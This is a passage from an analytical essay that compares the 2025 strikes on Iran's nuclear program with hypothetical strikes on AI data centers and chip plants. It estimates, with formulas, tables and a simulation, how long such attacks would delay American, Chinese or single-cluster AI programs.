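| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked in June 2025 | "Maybe a few months" | Setback to the program |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, June 2025 | "Matter of months" | Time until Iran could enrich again |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years, probably closer to two | Setback to the program |
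| CSIS, 2025 | 1–3 months with the stockpile; at least 6–12 without it | Time to produce material for one bomb |
| US intelligence agencies, after June 2025 | 9–12 months, up from 3–6 before the strikes | Time to produce the material and build a bomb |

Several of these estimates could be right at once because they measure different things. Iran might need years to rebuild three large enrichment plants but only months to produce enough material for one bomb in a small plant. The intelligence agencies' figures imply a delay of about six months, since Iran would need 9 to 12 months instead of the 3 to 6 it had needed before.

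The largest disagreement was over the uranium that Iran had already enriched. CSIS's short estimate assumes that Iran could reach this stockpile and had centrifuges in storage to finish enriching it. Its long estimate assumes that Iran would have to rebuild much of its centrifuge capacity and then start again from low-enriched uranium. The steps CSIS describes for the long case would take roughly 9 to 17 months if done one after another, longer than its headline range. Israeli officials thought the stockpile was buried, and the Israeli commission's "many years" depended on Iran not regaining access to nuclear material.

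The assessments also drew on different evidence. CSIS notes that Israel reportedly had agents on the ground, while the American agencies and the IAEA may have relied more on satellite images and seismic data. Israeli analysts seem to have assumed that Iran would abandon the bombed sites and build new ones, while American analysts seem to have assumed that it would repair them. The leaked American assessment was preliminary and made with low confidence. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press that it contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" the program. Both governments had publicly promised to end the program, so their public claims of lasting damage deserve some skepticism.

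Later events fit neither extreme well. Albright and colleagues found minimal rebuilding after five months, and by November 2026, 17 months after the strikes, there was still no public confirmation that Iran was enriching uranium again. That is longer than "a few months", but the estimates described how quickly Iran could recover if it tried. It may have chosen to wait, since its leaders knew that rebuilding could provoke another attack.

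### The uranium that survived

When the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Iran had therefore already done much of the work of producing weapons-grade material, and the strikes probably did not destroy the stockpile.

Nobody outside Iran knows exactly where the uranium is. The IAEA believed that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan when the war began, but it has had no access since. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate from Albright's institute that 265 to 287 kilograms remain at Isfahan and the rest is at Fordow and Natanz. The uranium is stored as gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could in principle move it without heavy equipment.

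The war that began on February 28, 2026, changed little in this respect. American forces concentrated on conventional military targets, while Israel also hit some nuclear facilities, including a uranium-processing plant in March. In early May, sources told Reuters that American agencies still thought Iran would need 9 to 12 months to build a bomb. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, said that Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, probably in places American munitions could not reach. Trump administration officials considered sending troops to seize the material.

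Iran then made the stockpile harder to reach. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) reported that Iran had collapsed tunnels and mined access points, which would also let it claim that it could not hand the uranium over. In June, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that a memorandum between the two governments required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. But in November Iran ruled out sending the material abroad, according to *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (International Business Times, 2026). The two governments were still negotiating.

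The strikes also ended most of the IAEA's monitoring of the program. Until June 2025 the agency had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. Since then its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, and Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant the day before the bombing began, and inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

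### From centrifuges to chips

Data centers correspond to Iran's enrichment plants, and chip plants to its centrifuge workshops. AI chips are more like centrifuges than stored uranium, because they do useful work for years and destroying them prevents only future work. Stored uranium is more like a trained model, which is the product of computing already done.

A trained model is much easier to protect than uranium. Iran has one stockpile, which it can hide or bury but not copy. A developer can keep copies of a model in several countries, so a strike on the data center that trained it would not necessarily destroy it.

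AI is more vulnerable in another respect, because a model needs chips every time it runs. Once Iran had enough weapons-grade uranium, it would no longer need centrifuges to use its bombs, so bombing its enrichment plants would do nothing to weapons that already existed. If the danger comes from thousands of copies of an AI researcher working at once, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, destroying data centers would reduce it even after training had finished.

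The amount of work left also matters in both cases. Iran's stockpile was so close to weapons grade that a few surviving centrifuges could finish enriching it. CSIS's short estimate requires less than a tenth as many cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, as Iran had installed before the strikes. An AI program one short training run away from its goal could likewise manage with a small fraction of its chips. But physics fixes how much enriched uranium a bomb needs (CSIS uses about 25 kilograms), while nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AI needs, and better algorithms lower that amount every year.

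Stocks of centrifuges and AI chips grow at very different rates. CSIS assumes that Iran's damaged industry could make only 75 to 100 centrifuges a month. At that rate, it would take 18 to 24 years to replace the 22,000 it lost. If the world's AI compute keeps growing at its recent pace, chip plants will double it in the next seven to nine months. An AI program that lost the same share of its chips would therefore be set back much less than Iran was, unless the attacker also stopped the supply of new ones.

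An AI program that lost its chip suppliers would still have nearly all its chips, so stopping chip production would not work like stopping Germany's bearing or fuel production. Each new German tank needed new bearings, and the stock of bearings had to last until production recovered. German forces burned fuel every day. Their reserves were almost gone after about six months, and pilot training and tank movements had begun to suffer before then.

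AI data centers are more spread out than Iran's enrichment program, which had three working plants. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, some still unfinished, and has not mapped many others. Chip production, however, is more concentrated than Germany's bearing industry was. Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings, while Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's leading-edge AI chips, so stocks and substitutes would have to cover a much larger shortfall if its plants were lost. Modern weapons are also much more accurate than the bombers of 1943, and the damage in Iran took 12 days, so a single attack on a factory could now probably do more damage than Schweinfurt suggests.

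Both campaigns mainly hit plants on enemy territory. Germany also bought bearings from neutral Sweden, whose manufacturer SKF was one of the largest in the world. In 1944 the Allies pressed SKF to cut its deliveries to Germany and offered it compensation, but they did not bomb its Swedish factories. An attacker who wanted to stop the flow of chips to an American or Chinese program would likewise find that most of them come from countries that are not its enemy.

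Iran's response to inspectors may be the most direct warning for a state that wants to limit AI by force. A data center is easier to find than a cylinder of gas, but outside observers cannot easily tell how many chips it contains or what they are being used for. A treaty like MIRI's would rely on inspectors to find out. If a state expelled them after an attack, the attacker would have to decide whether to strike again with less information than it had before the first strike.

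## How long each kind of strike would delay a frontier program

One can roughly estimate the delay in months from either kind of strike using the damage it does and the growth rates of AI compute, if one assumes at first that a program needs only a certain number of chips.

### Destroying chips while the plants keep running

Call the program's present stock of chips 1, and suppose it grows by a factor g each year, so that after t years it is g^t. A strike destroys a share f of the stock today, and new chips keep arriving on schedule. After t years the program then has g^t − f. Without the strike, it would have reached k times today's stock when g^t equaled k. With the strike, it gets there when g^t equals k + f. The difference between the two dates is

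delay in years = ln(1 + f/k) / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is at least 1. The table uses g = 3.3, Emberson's estimate for the world's stock. The five largest American sites hold about a sixth of American compute, which gives the first row.

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay in returning to today's stock | Delay in reaching twice today's stock | Delay in reaching ten times today's stock |
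|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 1.5 months | 0.8 months | 5 days |
| Half | 4.1 months | 2.2 months | 15 days |
| Nine tenths | 6.5 months | 3.7 months | 26 days |

Destroying every chip the program has would delay it only by the time its stock normally takes to double, because the plants would deliver as many chips in that time as the program lost. That is seven months if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year and nearly nine if it grows 2.6-fold. Wildeford and Delaney made the same objection without numbers in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), arguing that companies can rebuild data centers and move training elsewhere.

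The delay is longer for a program whose chip stock grows more slowly. The stock of chips inside China may have grown only about 1.5-fold in 2026. At that rate, losing nine tenths of it would delay the program by 19 months, and losing half would delay it by a year. Imported and smuggled chips would shorten both delays. Destroying a given share of China's chips would therefore cause about three times as much delay as destroying the same share of America's.

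The formula also assumes that every new chip has a building to go into. The chips due next year already have places planned for them, so losing a building adds to the delay only if some of those chips were meant for it. This would often be true, because companies fill their campuses in stages. If half of the new chips were meant for destroyed sites and sat in storage instead, a program that lost nine tenths of its stock would need a little over ten months to recover, compared with 6.5 months in the table.

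Getting power could delay recovery more than construction does. The Carnegie Endowment built a financial model of data centers and found that the time needed to get power matters most, ahead of energy prices and taxes. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. Owners therefore have a strong reason to hurry, but governments and utilities mostly control the permits and grid connections that hold them up. After an attack, a government could waive permits more easily than it could supply a spare gigawatt of power.

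A program may already have more chips than its next step requires. If the step needs half of today's stock, destroying a third of the chips does not delay it. Destroying nine tenths interrupts it for about three and a half months, until new deliveries bring the stock back to half of today's level.

### Stopping new chips

If an attacker spares the data centers but stops new chips from arriving for T years, and the plants then resume at their old output and growth rate, the program's stock of chips stays flat for T years and then grows as it would have, T years late. This delays only the work that needs more than today's stock. The actual threshold is somewhat higher, because chips already in production would keep arriving for two to four months. At 3.3-fold annual growth, they could bring the stock to about 1.2 to 1.5 times its present size.

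A single badly damaged leading-edge fab would plausibly stop production for six months to two years, so a stoppage across the whole chip supply would last at least that long. For a program that needs ten times today's stock of chips, a six-month stoppage is seven times as long as the 26-day delay from losing nine tenths of its chips.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the assumption that plants resume at their old output. If their owners instead kept expanding during the stoppage, so that production restarted at the level it would have reached anyway, a one-year stoppage would delay the tenfold stock by only about two months, because the chips lost that year would be few compared with those made afterward. Bombing would probably interrupt expansion as well as production. An embargo would leave the plants standing and might not interrupt expansion, so it could cause less delay than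 a bombing that stopped deliveries for the same time.

A partial stoppage of the chip supply can delay a program almost as much as a complete one. If Taiwan's plants stopped and a program received only the remaining tenth of the chips it expected, its stock of chips would take two years to double instead of seven months.

If the attacker destroys both the chips and the plants, the two delays add up. A program that lost nine tenths of its chips and received no new ones for a year would need 18.5 months to return to its present stock and would reach ten times that stock almost 13 months late. Unlike either strike alone, the combination also holds the program at a tenth of its computing power for a full year, which delays even work that its present stock could easily do.

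These delays apply only to chips. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI* (April 2026) considered what many more months without shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would do to AI chips and data centers. It treated compute as the main physical input to AI and judged that a conflict was much less likely to disrupt labor and data. After a strike on compute, a program would likewise still have most of its researchers, data, algorithms and saved models.

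### Pooling the surviving chips

A government could respond to either kind of strike by giving one program most of the surviving chips. Suppose the program had a share p of the stock before the strike, the strike destroys a fraction f of the stock, and the program receives a share c of what remains. It then has c(1 − f) of the original stock, which is less than it had before only if f is greater than 1 − p/c.

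Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If the program's share p is 12 percent and the government gives the program 90 percent of the surviving chips, it loses computing power only if the attacker destroys more than about 87 percent of all chips. This holds even if the attacker concentrates on the program's own data centers, because the government can replace those chips with other companies' chips.

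The example's assumptions favor the defender. The American government could requisition only the chips within its reach, roughly 72 percent of the world total. The program's 12 percent of the world's compute is about 17 percent of America's, which lowers the share of the stock an attacker must destroy before the program loses computing power to 81 percent. Requisitioning 90 percent of the surviving chips would also be hard, because some would be running hospital software, military systems or other essential services. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium processors need different software, so a developer could not move its work onto all of them immediately. If the program could use only half of the surviving American chips, the threshold would fall to two thirds.

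Pooling also works less well as the leading companies' share of the stock grows. A program that held 40 percent of the stock before the strike and received 90 percent of what survived would have less than it started with once the attacker had destroyed 56 percent.

Pooling would work very well against a strike on chip plants alone. The program's computing power would rise from 12 percent of the stock to 90 percent, a 7.5-fold increase. At the fourfold yearly growth OpenAI managed in 2024 and 2025, that increase would have taken 17 months. If new chips stopped for a year, the pooled program would have more computing power throughout that year than it had planned. The government could have pooled the chips without any attack, but an attack would make the order much easier to justify.

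### A simulation of strikes on both countries

A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese AI computing power, published with its code, adds software progress to this arithmetic. Its targets are levels of effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. One target corresponds to an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, and the other to superintelligence. The simulation takes the growth of compute from a forecast of world chip production, and each country's share and how concentrated it is from Epoch AI's records of individual data centers. In the simulation, China's share of world compute starts at 14 percent, as implied by Zakaria's and Corvino's estimates, and falls to 9 percent by the date of the strike because the United States closes some of the routes by which China gets foreign chips.

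The simulation projects software progress using a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, developers find better algorithms faster when they have more compute, and faster still once AI does part of the research. The simulation then reduces a country's compute and measures how much later the country reaches each target.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the program |
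|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 50 to 90 percent of present compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal | The main logic and packaging plants | Largest delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attacker strikes early |
| Medium | Both at once | A similar largest delay, which holds up better for later strikes |
| Maximal | Both, then 90 percent of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years in any scenario. In the pooling runs, the leading company received nine tenths of the surviving chips and of all later deliveries, and used them entirely for research. Before the strike, it had used 37 percent of its compute to serve customers. Pooling nearly canceled the effect of the medium strike, and it could leave the leading program better off than before if the attacker struck only the chip plants.

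The results differ between the two countries mainly because America has much more compute. China would have to hit many more sites than the United States would, with forces less able to operate far from home. Striking TSMC would also cut off many of China's own chips. The United States would still have to hit dozens of targets in a nuclear-armed country.

The simulation probably underestimates the number of data centers. It assumes that the trend toward giant campuses will leave most of each country's compute in a few dozen places, but more than half of the world's compute was outside the 86 sites that Epoch AI had mapped by September 2026. Destroying nine tenths of American compute would therefore mean striking well over a hundred sites, so hardly anyone could cause the delays simulated for that case.

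By contrast, the simulation's treatment of investment shortens its estimated delays. It assumes that companies or governments keep to their building plans after an attack, with the caveat that private investors would probably be frightened off. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to approach $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1 percent of world output, and notes that this spending already consumes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion, which leaves little slack. If an attack cut the growth of American compute to 1.5-fold a year, recovering from the loss of nine tenths of the stock would take 19 months, as in the Chinese case. The Gulf strikes did not stop the planned campuses there, but investors might react differently to an attack on the centers of the industry. Recovery would then depend largely on whether governments paid for it.

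The simulation also leaves out high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It assumes that the HBM makers survive and that losing the main logic and packaging plants alone would remove over 90 percent of new compute for years. That is reasonable for the American program, since memory is useless without processors. But SK Hynix and Samsung could stockpile HBM during the stoppage, so AI chip output might recover quickly once logic production returned, at least until the stockpile ran out. The omission matters more for China, where memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Destroying some of SMIC's logic capacity might therefore reduce that output by less than the lost capacity would suggest, while attacking CXMT's memory plants would reduce it by more. A complete model would include strikes on HBM plants as another way to stop the American supply.

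### How lost computing power slows research

The assumption about software matters most. If the operations needed for a given capability kept falling by two thirds a year, Scher and colleagues' rate, regardless of how many chips the program had, a one-year stop in new chips would delay a threefold gain in effective compute by about six months instead of a year. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take chips, so a strike would also slow that work by an uncertain amount.

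*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. Gan multiplies this by a second factor, which grows as AI models become better at helping with research. The numbers are illustrative assumptions rather than measurements.

The second factor depends only on how capable the AI already is, so each stage of progress requires a fixed amount of research, measured as the sum over time of the square root of compute. A strike changes only how fast that total accumulates, so the second factor does not affect the length of the delay, and the delay to any milestone can be calculated from the path of compute alone. The table assumes that compute grows 3.3-fold a year and that the program spends a constant share of its compute on research.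 The last column assumes that a program with 12 percent of the chip stock receives 90 percent of surviving and new chips after the strike.

| Strike | Milestone otherwise 3 months away | Otherwise 1 year away | Otherwise 2 years away | Otherwise 1 year away, chips pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths of the chips destroyed | 2.2 months late | 2.9 months late | 2.2 months late | 4 months early |
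| No new chips for a year | 0.2 months late | 4 months late | 8 months late | 6 months early |
| Both | 7.2 months late | 12.7 months late | 13.1 months late | 4 months late |

Under these assumptions, neither strike alone comes close to stopping a program that is a year from its goal. A strike on data centers delays the program by two to three months whenever it happens. A strike on chip plants causes almost no delay when the goal is three months away and an eight-month delay when it is two years away. Only striking both causes a delay of more than a year, and pooling removes most of that delay.

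If the pace of progress instead rose in direct proportion to compute, the delays to the one-year milestone without pooling would be 3.5 months from striking the data centers, 7.5 months from striking the chip plants and 15 months from striking both. The ranking would stay the same, but it could change if progress depended on single training runs too large for the installed chips. The simpler rule would then apply, and the program would wait the full year of the stoppage.

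The square-root rule also agrees with the simulation's three-year ceiling. A program held permanently at a tenth of its present computing power would take 4.3 years to reach a milestone now one year away, a delay of 3.3 years. To cause this delay, the attacker would have to destroy nine tenths of the chips and prevent any from being replaced.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers a rougher conversion, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute would need 23 months to reach the rival's present level, which fits the top of that range. A program that lost nine tenths of its chips in a strike would recover much faster, because it would still receive deliveries sized for its original stock. The conversion applies to a lasting disadvantage,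 which an attacker could impose only by striking repeatedly or by keeping the supply of new chips small.

### Are enough chips already installed?

If the chips needed to automate AI research are already running, a strike on chip plants comes too late to prevent it. In Gan's scenario, an AI that automates machine learning engineering leads, after 18 months of research at full speed, to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months during that period. If chip production ended completely and permanently at the start, the same research would take about 32 months by Gan's equation, a delay of 14 months. Destroying nine tenths of the chips at the start while production continued would delay it by two months.

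Epoch AI reaches a similar view by different reasoning. It expects the leading labs' compute to grow more slowly within a few years, when they run out of capacity to take over from other users, but sees no reason for this to halt progress. Companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing power, and chips keep improving.

Software might advance faster still. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, gives its author's median guess for the first year after full automation as a million-fold gain in effective compute. Losing nine tenths of the chips would be a tenfold loss. If the guess were right and research kept its pace, the program would make up that loss in two months. Research would slow somewhat, because experiments need chips. But a program gaining so much from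 software could lose most of its hardware and still end the year with far more effective compute than it had at the start.

Running the automated researchers may take fairly few chips. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have provided about 170 H100-equivalents per copy, or 17 after the loss of nine tenths of the stock. Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips a copy would need, but one server today holds eight and can often serve many users at once. The leading American programs probably already have enough chips to run 10,000 copies, though perhaps not at 100 times human speed. The supply of chips for experiments is more likely to be the limit, and Gan's square-root rule is a better guide to that limit.

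China is much less likely to be in this position. By Zakaria's count, all Chinese companies together had only about a seventh of the world's compute, and no single developer had all of that. Plant strikes could therefore still prevent a Chinese program from reaching a threshold that an American one had already passed, but they would also freeze everyone else's chip supply.

### Striking early or late

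An attack on chip plants would delay a frontier program most when the program is years from a dangerous capability, because most of the chips it will need do not yet exist. At that stage, however, hardly any government would have enough evidence of danger to justify such an attack, especially in a third country. By the time the evidence is convincing, the chips will be installed, and only an attack on data centers would have much effect.

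In Gan's scenario, AI capability takes about 15 months to rise halfway and only three more to rise the rest of the way, so a government might have little time to act. If it waited for the halfway point and then stopped all new chips, it would delay the end of the rise by about a week. Destroying nine tenths of the program's data center capacity at that point would delay it by about two months.

A reader who defended MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney argued that fully automated research would take months and that other states could detect and disrupt it. That may be enough time to detect such a program but not to try milder measures first. MIRI notes that one purpose of an escalation ladder is to let a state try early measures it has doubts about before deciding whether it needs stronger ones. Each attempt takes time, so in a three-month window a government might not reach physical attacks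 until the program had nearly finished.

Attacks on data centers could also become less effective over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as algorithms, hardware and distributed training improve, developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without big data centers. No one can say when they will be able to reach the latest frontier that way, since it keeps moving. But the computing power needed for any fixed capability falls every year, so an attacker trying to keep a particular capability from a rival would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

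An attacker could avoid this timing problem only by striking both foreign chip plants and data centers in a rival's homeland, and then bombing new data centers as they open, probably for years. At that point, the delay to the AI program would be a minor consequence of a war between major powers.

### A state with one cluster and no fabs

A data center strike would cause a much longer delay for a state that runs its AI program in one data center and buys all its chips abroad. With no surviving chips to pool, the state could recover only as fast as it could buy replacements. If it adds half a cluster's worth of chips each year, losing the cluster would delay its program by two years, compared with seven months for an American program that lost everything.

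Suppliers would have little reason to hurry a small buyer's order while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is sold out, so the buyer would wait behind much larger customers. If the governments that control chip exports refused to let it buy replacements, it would have to turn to smugglers.

After a strike on a data center, construction could delay a program even if replacement chips were available. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi is an example, although its main user will be OpenAI and not an Emirati program. It is due to grow from about 250,000 to about 2 million H100-equivalents in just over a year. At that rate, less than two months' worth of new chips would replace the first phase, but a new campus with enough power would take more than a year to build.

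Striking chip plants would make no sense against such a state. Its cluster would keep running, and the attacker would halt the whole world's chip supply to deny a few chips to one buyer. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is only about a quarter of one percent of the world's stock in late 2026. Refusing to sell to that state would also deny it new chips, without harming anyone else's supply. If the danger came from chips already installed, the data center would be the only target worth considering.

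The cluster would also be hard to protect. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares them to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists, and adds that an adversary could also act through cyberattacks, supply chains, or local resentment of the power and water projects that data centers need. Any of these threatens the whole program of a state with one site, whereas a state with a hundred sites could withstand losing one.

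A state with only one cluster is close to the case Yudkowsky had in mind in 2023, a single "rogue datacenter" outside an agreement. Force would be most effective against such a program, but the program would rarely be the most dangerous one. Even the largest data center holds only 3 to 4 percent of the world's compute, about a third of the share OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so a one-cluster state would probably be some way behind the frontier.

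That distance offers less safety each year. If the operations needed for a given capability keep falling by two thirds a year, a training run that takes a million chips today will take about 110,000 in two years, which would fit in one fairly ordinary campus. The state might also not need to train a model if it could steal or download a capable one and run it on its own cluster. Copies of the model would survive an attack, and the state could still rent chips in another country to run them. To stop the program there, the attacker would have to strike a third country or persuade its government to end the lease.

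The state could cheaply limit its losses by dividing its chips between distant sites before an attack. If it split them equally between two sites and the attacker found and destroyed only one, the state would keep half its computing power.
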